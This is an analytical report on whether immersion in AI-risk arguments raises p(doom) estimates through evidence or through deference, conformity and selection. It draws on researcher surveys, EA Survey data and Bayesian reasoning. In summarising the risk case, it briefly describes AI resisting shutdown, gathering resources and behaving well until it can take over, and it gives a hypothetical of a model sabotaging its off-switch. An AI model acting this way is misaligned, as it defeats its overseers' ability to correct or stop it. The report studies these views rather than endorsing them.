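# Does immersion in AI risk arguments change estimates through evidence or through social convergence?

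## What would count as learning from evidence, and what as social convergence?

Informed people disagree enormously about the chance that artificial intelligence will end humanity or do it equally permanent harm. The high estimates cluster in the AI alignment community, which consists of the researchers, funders, forum writers and readers who organise around reducing risk from advanced AI. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, or to the rationalist movement, which grew up around online forums about better reasoning.

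In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited eleven specialists through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Their median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, against 0.1% among a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is probably wider than random samples would show.

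People worried about AI risk explain the gap between their estimates and other people's by saying that they have read the arguments and most others have not. Their critics say that anyone who spends years among people who expect a disaster will come to expect it too. Both explanations appeal to immersion, meaning sustained contact with the arguments and with the people who make them. These two kinds of contact usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one changes people's estimates.

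The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, but nobody knows how to specify exactly the right aims for it. Companies train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody knows how to check that training has produced the right aims either. Grace and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A slightly wrong aim is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable system would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone switching it off, because both help with almost any aim. Specialists call this tendency instrumental convergence, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats it as a fundamental concept of the field. Such a system might behave well for as long as it needed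 human cooperation and then take over, without necessarily hating anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that most goals could make use of resources humans are using now. In a slower version of the argument, called gradual disempowerment, the economy, the state and other institutions each drift out of human influence without any single moment of takeover.

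Sceptics accept some of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans in most economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

### What the number refers to

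P(doom) is the half-joking name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Someone can think it likely that humans will permanently lose control of their future but unlikely that they will die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who gives a catastrophe probability to state the event, the circumstances and the time span. It also notes that slow institutional change could permanently deprive people of meaningful agency without any catastrophe.

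The time span of an estimate matters. As Grace points out in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods, a 5% chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5% chance for all time. The reverse does not hold, so the same person can give very different numbers for "by 2100" and "ever". The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended it at 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. When the institute asked instead about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or very low well-being along with extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. The higher estimate was more than a hundred times the lower one on the first question, and a third higher on the second.

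Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who agree on both figures, and differ only over how fast AI will improve, will report different p(doom)s.

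Even small changes of wording can move a median. Grace and colleagues asked one random group about AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another about human inability to control AI causing the same thing. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10% and the first's was 5%. The two groups' answers differed only slightly, with 51% of the second group giving at least 10%, against 47% of the first. Because people answer in round numbers, a few responses are enough to move a median from one round number to the next.

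So comparing two groups' figures proves little by itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before the event began. Researchers had answered 5% to the question from which the audience's was adapted. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to a qualification added to the question, the use of answer boxes instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

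A single probability is also ambiguous in a way that better wording would not fix. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that it hides how much of a person's uncertainty is randomness and how much is ignorance. He splits an opinion into three parts that sum to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A p(doom) of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the view of someone who considers the odds settled, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, the view of someone who has almost nothing to go on. The second person should move a long way on modest evidence, and perhaps on a friend's opinion, while the first should hardly move.

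### How far evidence should move an estimate

The standard account of how evidence should change a probability is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when one writes it in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so 5% is 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose testers catch a new AI model sabotaging its own off-switch, and a reader who starts at 5% judges this three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 19, or about 14%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and accepts the same ratio arrives at about 0.3%. Both have updated correctly and are still far apart, so lasting disagreement does not by itself show that either is stubborn.

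The rule also helps in judging whether a change of mind was too large. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* records that Dan Hendrycks, a drafter of the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, raised his estimate of the probability of doom from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. His odds went from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. The question is whether the events of those two years were sixteen times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. It is doubtful that anyone could answer this, but it is the right question, and saying that he changed his mind after ChatGPT came out does not answer it.

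The rule is harder to apply to arguments than to facts. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already sees every consequence of what it knows, so it would learn nothing from an argument that contains no new facts. Real people miss consequences, so they can learn a good deal from one. How much it should change their estimates depends on a ratio: how likely they were to meet an argument this convincing if its conclusion is true, compared with if it is false. When a large group of clever people has spent twenty years refining the case for one conclusion, that ratio may be closer to one than it seems, which would make the argument weaker evidence.

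### Four processes

A group can come to hold higher estimates than its surroundings in four ways. Its members may have updated on evidence, changing their probabilities because of facts or arguments and by about as much as these warrant. They may have deferred, taking other people's beliefs as evidence. They may have conformed, shifting what they say or even what they think in order to fit in. Or nobody may have changed at all, and the difference comes from selection, that is, from who joins, stays, answers surveys or gets a hearing. If each process worked alone, one would expect roughly this:

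| | Change in the same person | Quality of the argument | Outside events | Private and public answers | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-driven updating | Yes, up or down | Matters a great deal | Move estimates directly | Agree | Keep their estimates |
| Deference | Yes, towards people they trust | Matters less than who believes it | Work mainly through trusted people's reactions | Agree | Drift towards whomever they trust next |
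| Conformity | Yes, towards the group | Matters little | Matter once the group has moved | Public answer sits closer to the group's | Revert, often soon |
| Selection | No | Affects only who joins | Affect only who joins or leaves | Agree | Differed before they left |

Psychologists have compared private and public answers since Solomon Asch's line experiments in the 1950s. Asch put one real participant among actors who unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. In one of the experiments that Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) review in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, participants went along with the wrong answer on 43% of the critical trials when they spoke aloud and on 12.5% when they answered privately. People under no group pressure erred about 1% of the time. The fall from 43% to 12.5% measures what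 Sowden and colleagues call normative influence, the wish for acceptance. The private errors above the 1% baseline look like informational influence, where people treat the others' answers as evidence about the line.

Those proportions are a poor guide to p(doom). Informational influence is thought to be strongest when the truth is unclear, and humanity's fate is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so deference should account for a much larger share. The private test also misses people who have sincerely changed their minds in order to belong, because they will give the same number in private as in public.

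Another way to test for social convergence is to pay people for correct answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Nobody can run the equivalent test for extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. However, in an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, payment reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because people who badly want to be right about something difficult rely more on others.

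Deference falls between learning from evidence and social convergence. It works socially, but it can also be good reasoning, as when a patient believes a doctor. Under Bayes' rule, if a friend's worry is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, it deserves a likelihood ratio of two. Five friends who became worried independently would together justify a factor of 32, enough to raise someone's estimate from 5% to 63%. If all five got their worry from the same essay, they justify a factor of about two, and the estimate should stay under 10%. People can't tell which case they are in from the feeling of being surrounded by thoughtful, worried people. Less worried people defer to their peers too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whether their own peers would change their minds over time was a highly informative crux for both camps, meaning that the answer would substantially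 change their estimates.

Responding more to strong arguments than to weak ones is perhaps the clearest sign that people are updating on evidence, but detecting it takes a careful study design. Franzen and Mader cite a study by Mallinson and Hatemi in which 8% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after reading contrary information, and 38% did so after a face-to-face discussion. These figures are rough because the study had only 58 participants. A discussion also combines new arguments, other people's opinions and the discomfort of standing alone, so any of the three could explain the larger effect.

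### How selection can imitate persuasion

Selection is the easiest of the four to overlook, because from the outside it can look just like a community talking itself into alarm. If 900 people hold a p(doom) of 2% and 100 hold 30%, their mean is 4.8%. Suppose a community forms around the risk, and worried people are keener to join, so 20% of them do, compared with 1% of the rest. The community then has 20 members at 30% and 9 at 2%, for a mean of about 21%.

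Now suppose that nobody changes their mind, but each year 30% of the low group leave because they find the preoccupation odd, while only 5% of the high group leave. After three years, about 3 of the nine in the low group and 17 of the twenty in the high group remain, and the mean has risen to about 26%. An observer who surveyed the community annually would see estimates rise steadily with length of membership and might well conclude that immersion raises them. Those who had left would average about 11%, which would look very much like people coming to their senses once away from the group.

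The joining and leaving rates are invented, so the example shows only that selection could produce a gap of this size. Finding out whether it does would require asking the same people for their estimates before they join and again later, including those who quit.

### Social causes and truth

A belief with a social cause may still be true. Most people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun learned it from a teacher and never checked. Discovering a social cause removes the extra confidence that came from the number of believers, because each person's belief no longer counts as independent evidence. It doesn't change the strength of the arguments.

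Low estimates of AI risk are open to the same suspicion. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These researchers know the technology and may be right. But a doctoral student who hears this view from every senior colleague has reason to defer to them, and also has a social reason to conform, since Field finds people in this debate using "doomer" as an insult. Each side is quick to see such influences in the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for delays in safety work, two who attributed existential fear to fiction and culture, and one who attributed it to male status anxiety.

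Selection also changes the average estimate outside the community. In the example above, the 971 people who never joined average 4.3%, half a percentage point below the original population, only because a fifth of the worried people joined.

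## Do people who know the arguments better give higher risk estimates?

On average, people who know the arguments better give higher risk estimates, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the alignment community and its sceptics. The evidence comes mostly from surveys that questioned each person once. One of the largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it four times. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15% of those with working addresses took part. Grace ran another edition in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon".

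Nearly everyone who took the survey answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three wordings of this question, and only one wording set a deadline (a hundred years). For the other, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

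Respondents also rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The 621 who chose "very little" or "a little" had talked about the topic a few times at most. The 1,113 who chose "a lot" or "a great deal" had at least thought about it enough to have their own views.

| | Little thought | A lot of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 9% |
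| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, as printed | 34% | 71% |
| Share giving an extremely good outcome more than 10%, as printed | 68% | 41% |

On the extinction question, the two medians correspond to odds of 1 to 19 and about 1 to 10. Moving from the first to the second would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of just under two. Moving from 5% to 25%, the median among the worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, would require a ratio of more than six, although the questions were not identical.

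In her account of the survey's methods, Grace instead emphasises that the median among people who had thought little about the subject was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is compatible with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot. Including their higher estimates would raise the mean, but so many people answered exactly 5% that the middle answer is still 5%.

Across the three wordings, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median respondent was just below 10%. Few people are likely to have answered exactly 9%, so a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot implies that about half of them gave 10% or more, compared with about 44% of everyone else. The near-doubling of the median therefore corresponds to a difference of about six percentage points in the share who gave 10% or more.

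The shares printed in the table, which suggest a much larger difference, cannot be right. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same figures. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median would be above 10%, but the paper reports a median of 5% for that group. Also, only 38% of the whole sample gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so the 71% could be right only if almost none of the thousand or so people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought did so. Most likely the 71% and the 41% were swapped. The shares for an extremely bad outcome would then be 34% and 41%, a gap close to the six points on the extinction question. The swap is a conjecture, but the 71% is unreliable because it contradicts the rest of the paper.

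People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave a higher median estimate for extremely good outcomes. They seem to expect AI to change more, for better as well as for worse. This fits people who have come to take very capable AI seriously, and it is harder to explain if they had merely absorbed other people's pessimism. But the survey is a weak test of immersion, because a researcher can think a lot about such machines without meeting anyone from the alignment community.

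People who have thought a lot about AI risk give slightly higher estimates than other people, though more thought might have lowered them. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. She argues that if such comparisons corrected a common mistake, people who had thought a lot about AI risk would have come across some of them and would give much lower estimates than other people.

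AI researchers with long experience do not give higher risk estimates. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. Estimates show no clear trend with citation counts, and Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority matters little. They also cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which the third of American voters who had tried AI were less concerned about it than the rest. So the effect of familiarity seems to depend on whether a person knows the technology or the arguments for worrying about it.

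### Who answered the researcher survey

Critics of the survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying $50 for about 15 minutes' work and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and the next 5% had skipped the extinction question, the true median would still be 5%.

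The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person the team contacted. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of each group, so their underrepresentation could not have changed the results much. Selection could also work the other way, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

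Grace's best argument is that the median estimate was 5% even among people who had hardly thought about the subject. They had no strong reason to seek out the survey, so the overall median of 5% cannot be explained by alignment researchers being eager to respond.

This defence does not extend to the 9%. Grace thinks alignment researchers were probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues had been invited. Such people would belong to the group that had thought a lot about the subject. About a quarter of that group said it had been a particular interest of theirs, so a modest surplus of committed people among the respondents could account for some of the six-point difference. The survey is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers in general believe than of how their beliefs vary with familiarity.

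### Knowing the vocabulary

Field measured familiarity more directly, by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular terms, with five possible answers from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Field recruited them by sending 1,090 emails, mostly to authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% of recipients replied.

The most important term is instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable systems to gather resources and resist being switched off whatever their aims. In the paper's results, 21% of the experts knew the term fairly well or well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract wrongly gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it.

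The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity is therefore associated with about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With only 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.05 to −0.4.

Another comparison looks stronger but rests on a small group. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of the sample, about 25 people, knew the term fairly well or well, so the 15% is about four people.

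Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

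If all seven knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, as one would expect, the contrast between them and everyone else would alone produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred or so. Most of Field's result may therefore reflect the undisputed fact that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about its subject. Rerunning the analysis without the seven would settle this.

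Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. About half the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, though most of them had little or no familiarity with the term for a closely related idea. Conversely, anyone who knows "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, has very probably spent time reading the alignment community's writings. Only 8% knew that term well or fairly well. Field's questions may therefore measure contact with a community as much as understanding of its arguments, but answering this report's question requires separating the two.

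### Priorities and main worries

Nearly everyone involved in effective altruism has encountered the arguments about AI risk. In the EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement, more engaged respondents tend to give AI risk a higher priority.

That is probably the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring immersion, but the outcome is the priority people give to AI risk, not the probability they assign to it. Effective altruists choose causes partly by how much good an extra person or dollar could do. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may rank it first because few people work on it, and someone who puts it at 50% may rank it lower because they see nothing useful to do. Engagement could therefore raise the priority people give to AI risk without changing their p(doom). The most engaged people are also likely to be those who agreed with the movement's priorities to begin with.

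Researchers outside these circles can seem almost indifferent to extinction. In a survey of AI researchers published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, few respondents named extinction as their main worry. The survey was about 50% larger than Grace's, but Grace criticises its 4% response rate and its exclusion of about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Even if both surveys were perfect, this result would not contradict hers.

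When people name their main worry, they report only the harm they rank first. If a thousand researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance and were nearly certain that AI would spread false information widely, all of them might name misinformation. Nobody would then name extinction, even though the median estimate of its probability would be 5%. Respondents may also consider how soon a harm will come, or whether it falls within their own expertise.

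Grace's own survey shows a similar pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. It ranked first, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion, and both ranked well ahead of AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful. Yet the same sample gave medians of 5% and 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The survey can therefore be accurately cited both as evidence that experts worry about extinction and as evidence that they are more concerned about other problems.

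### Does the reading cause the worry?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This supports the suggestion, because if most experts already accept that much, perhaps the remaining doubters just haven't read the arguments. But 43% of respondents thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some written comments also raise substantive objections. One expert replied that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that today's language models have no motives or objectives of their own. This is a real disagreement, though more reading might change that expert's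 mind.

Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could conclude that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. Field's own inference draws on the same data and calls for as much caution as the sceptic's.

The causation may also run the other way, with people who are already worried seeking out the literature. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, was far more worried than AI researchers before the event began. If someone had surveyed the audience only afterward, that existing worry would have looked like an effect of the talks.

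A small difference in who takes up the subject could explain the researcher survey. Even if nobody ever changed their mind, the six-point difference would appear if 45% of the researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 39% of the others. It would also appear if worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to take up the subject, and thinking about it then brought six in every hundred of them up to 10% or more. Both explanations are believable, and both would produce the same survey answers.

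A shared cause could have the same effect. Field borrows from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt a distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. Someone inclined toward the philosophical approach would be more likely to read alignment theory and to find its conclusions credible, even if the reading itself had not changed their mind.

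Familiarity also depends on how people react to what they read first. Someone who finds an introductory essay weak will probably not go on to the technical literature, while someone who finds it alarming will keep reading for years. When surveyed later, the sceptic will say they have never heard of scalable oversight and be counted as uninformed, even though they considered the argument fairly and rejected it. Worried people may also overestimate how much they have thought about the subject, since worries tend to stay in the mind.

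Field assigned readings at random, which is a better test of cause, but the changes were too small to show a clear effect. Without random assignment, choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether each person's worry or reading came first.

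## How much of the gap comes from who joins, who leaves and who is heard?

Selection probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but not all of it, because some people became more concerned about AI after joining effective altruism. The most direct record of this comes from the EA Survey. Hurford and Barnett (2017) used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who answered in both 2015 and 2017, and checked how each person's priorities had changed.

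Thirty-six of them (19.57%) rated AI as a "top" or "near top" priority in 2017 but not in 2015. Seven (3.8%) moved the other way, for a net gain of 29. Other work on the far future gained 14, while global poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such a result. It leaves out the 141 people who stayed on the same side of the line and treats each of the 43 who crossed it as a coin toss, since random changes of mind should go up about as often as down. A fair coin tossed 43 times would split 36 to 7 or more unevenly about once in 110,000 attempts. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, and selection cannot be the full explanation either.

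The shift is weaker when only people's single top cause is counted. Twenty-four people made AI their top cause and 13 stopped doing so. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. Many of these people evidently came to think AI deserved serious attention, but it is less certain that there was a net shift towards putting it first.

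### What the matched answers leave open

The survey asked about priorities, so it can't show that anyone's p(doom) rose. The gain of 14 for other far-future work suggests that some people changed their values. Someone who comes to believe that future generations matter as much as the present one has a reason to rank AI higher, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

AI also advanced between the two surveys. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years before many specialists had expected. Hurford and Barnett had no comparison group outside the movement, so they could not separate the effect of such events from the effect of belonging to it. The survey's analysts have also said that its question about causes had a different format before 2017. A new format could change how people's answers were classified, though it would not obviously raise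 support for AI and lower support for politics.

The biggest problem is missing respondents. Peter Wildeford, who published the earlier analysis under the name Hurford, found in *EA Survey 2018* that only 16% of the effective altruists who gave an email address in 2015 reappeared with the same address in 2017. If the 184 are that 16%, about 970 others could not be tracked. Some had left the movement, and others had changed their address or skipped the survey.

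A net loss of 29 AI supporters among those 970, or 3% of them, would cancel the whole gain. That could easily have happened, because people whose support for AI fell had less reason to stay in a movement that was giving it more priority. The 36 people did change their answers, but their changes do not show that joining leads the average person to give AI a higher priority.

### Newcomers and veterans

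Hurford and Barnett also compared newcomers with veterans, as researchers often do when they can't follow the same people. They counted anyone who had heard of effective altruism by 2013 as a veteran. In 2017 about half the veterans rated AI as a top or near-top priority, and a smaller share of newcomers did. Hurford and Barnett thought this difference, together with the matched answers, suggested that exposure to the movement makes people more favourable to work on AI safety.

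Their own figures for global poverty show why comparing newcomers with veterans can mislead. In 2017 newcomers favoured poverty relief more than veterans did, which fits a popular story that people join for poverty relief and later move to AI. But in 2015 newcomers had favoured it less than veterans did, so the movement may simply have attracted different people in different years. Such comparisons can also miss changes in people's views. Newcomers and veterans supported animal welfare at similar rates in 2017, yet the people who answered twice had moved towards it.

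### Asking people whether they changed

Another approach is to ask members what they used to think. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered this question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI and other catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

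These answers allow a rough split between conversion and selection. When respondents had to pick one broad cause, 41% chose the long-term future. Of that group, 55% had changed cause since joining and 45% had not, so the 45% probably held that priority when they arrived. These figures cover only people who stayed long enough to answer.

The split could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 55% may have moved from one long-term cause to another, and some of the 45% may have read the arguments before they joined. People also remember their old opinions badly. The survey had no question about which cause switchers moved to, so the analysts had to infer it from other answers.

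People who had changed cause had been involved in the movement only slightly longer on average (3.6 years) than those who had not (3.2 years). Switching was more closely related to engagement, and people who called themselves highly engaged were more likely to have switched. In the 2020 survey, priorities were also more closely related to engagement than to years of membership. These results count against a slow effect of exposure that builds up over time. They fit with people changing their minds quickly when they get deeply involved, but they fit equally well with people getting deeply involved because they already agree.

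Members of LessWrong, the rationalist movement's main forum, had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI risk top priority, even after Rethink Priorities adjusted for the other traits it had measured. But its models explained at most 11% of the variation in how people rated any cause, so most of what shapes these priorities is not in the models.

Later surveys have mostly compared new samples. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that average ratings of AI risk rose steadily up to 2024. But without the same respondents each time, the rise could come from people changing their minds, joining or leaving.

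### Who joins and who leaves

Many members joined the movement because it worked on causes they already cared about. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had not been working on the causes that interested them most at the time, while 57.2% thought they probably would have. If nearly a third of members came for particular causes, a movement known for its concern about AI will recruit people who are already worried about AI, without having to persuade them.

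Many people also leave. Wildeford estimated that about 60% stay for four or five years, by comparing the number of people who took each early survey with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by the year of that survey. Those who leave often do so for reasons unrelated to AI. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, spoke to about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, who mentioned burnout, having children, moving house, personal conflicts and having no way to contribute. They also mentioned poor cultural fit, which could include being tired of hearing about AI.

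Some evidence suggests that disagreement over causes drives people away. In 2019, 18% of respondents to the EA Survey said their interest in the movement had fallen over the past year. Of these, 12% blamed a mismatch between their own causes and the community's, the second most common reason after being too busy. That is only about 2% of all respondents, but the survey missed people who had left altogether. In 2024, by contrast, respondents' intentions to stay hardly varied with how highly they prioritized AI risk.

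Social ties seem to make a bigger difference. *Retention in EA* also lists estimates by Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who puts the five-year drop-out rate at 10% for people who are highly engaged and socially integrated, and at 40% for those who have only signed a pledge to give away part of their income. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) reports a similar contrast. Between 50% and 70% of people who took part in projects run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2020 did so again in 2021, compared with 95.3% of a group who worked for effective altruist organisations. The centre checked the second group by hand but matched the first mainly by email address, which exaggerates the difference.

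Suppose half of a group is worried about AI, and that the worried members drop out at Todd's lowest rate and the others at his highest. Of every 100 members, 45 worried and 30 unworried would remain after five years, so departures would raise the worried share from 50% to 60%. The real difference in drop-out rates is surely smaller, because plenty of unworried people have friends and jobs in the movement. Who joins can change the share far more than who leaves, as it did in the invented population of 1,000 people.

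None of these studies asked former members for their p(doom). Their answers would help show whether members had been persuaded or had only gone along with the group.

### Which arguments get made

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) accepts that the risk is important and puts his own estimate at about 10%, but he objects to estimates such as 80% by 2070. He points out that a small and clever community has spent years producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

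Even if everyone were honest, we would expect the worried side to have more polished arguments. Someone who finds the idea absurd on first hearing it will not make a career of refuting it, so the sceptical case stays rough while the worried side keeps improving its replies. Sempere and his fellow forecasters compare this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on attacking it. The defenders have an answer to every common objection, so they look like the winners to a newcomer. One of the forecasters added that opponents of creationism, who were right, had built up similar collections of answers. A side with many prepared answers may therefore be correct, but having those answers is weak evidence that it is.

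*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length the economist Philip Trammell, who described a more exact version of this process. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who are not convinced drop out, and the rest hear replies to their remaining doubts. After several rounds, most people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

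Suppose an argument has five steps, each step convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and the rest leave. Of 1,000 people who start, 240 hear the last step and 168 accept it, so 70% of those who heard the whole argument are believers. If all 1,000 had to hear every step, and each step still convinced 70% of them at random, only 168 of them (17%) would accept all five. The believers can also truthfully tell any sceptic that most people who heard the step she rejects accepted it, because the sceptics rejected different steps.

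Trammell's filter would produce the pattern in the surveys, where people who know more about AI risk are somewhat more worried. It would also undermine the common complaint that critics haven't engaged with the arguments. An online exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces compares some movements to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible first message puts off people who would ask questions later, so the swindler doesn't waste time on them. An abrasive or outlandish opening can protect a set of beliefs in the same way, even if nobody intends it to.

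One reader of the post, Raemon, replied that he had held back from accepting the case for AI risk because clever people might argue him into believing something false. He moved toward accepting it over four years because the critics he read did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter limits how much anyone can learn from them. That seems right, because people who drop out early will give hasty objections whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is not far above one. A few critics who had studied the whole case and still rejected it would be much more informative, and Raemon said he had recently begun to find some who addressed most of the real points.

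### Replies to Sempere

A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for very high estimates, replied to Sempere that people have argued about AI risk for decades, so both sides have already found most of the important points. The staff member added that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less for finding the thousandth argument than for finding the tenth, and that anyone who suspects a filter can spend some extra time finding the other side's case and then judge it directly.

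This works only if someone has developed the other side's case. Sempere complains that the best objections may not have been written yet, because the people who could have written them went off to do something else.

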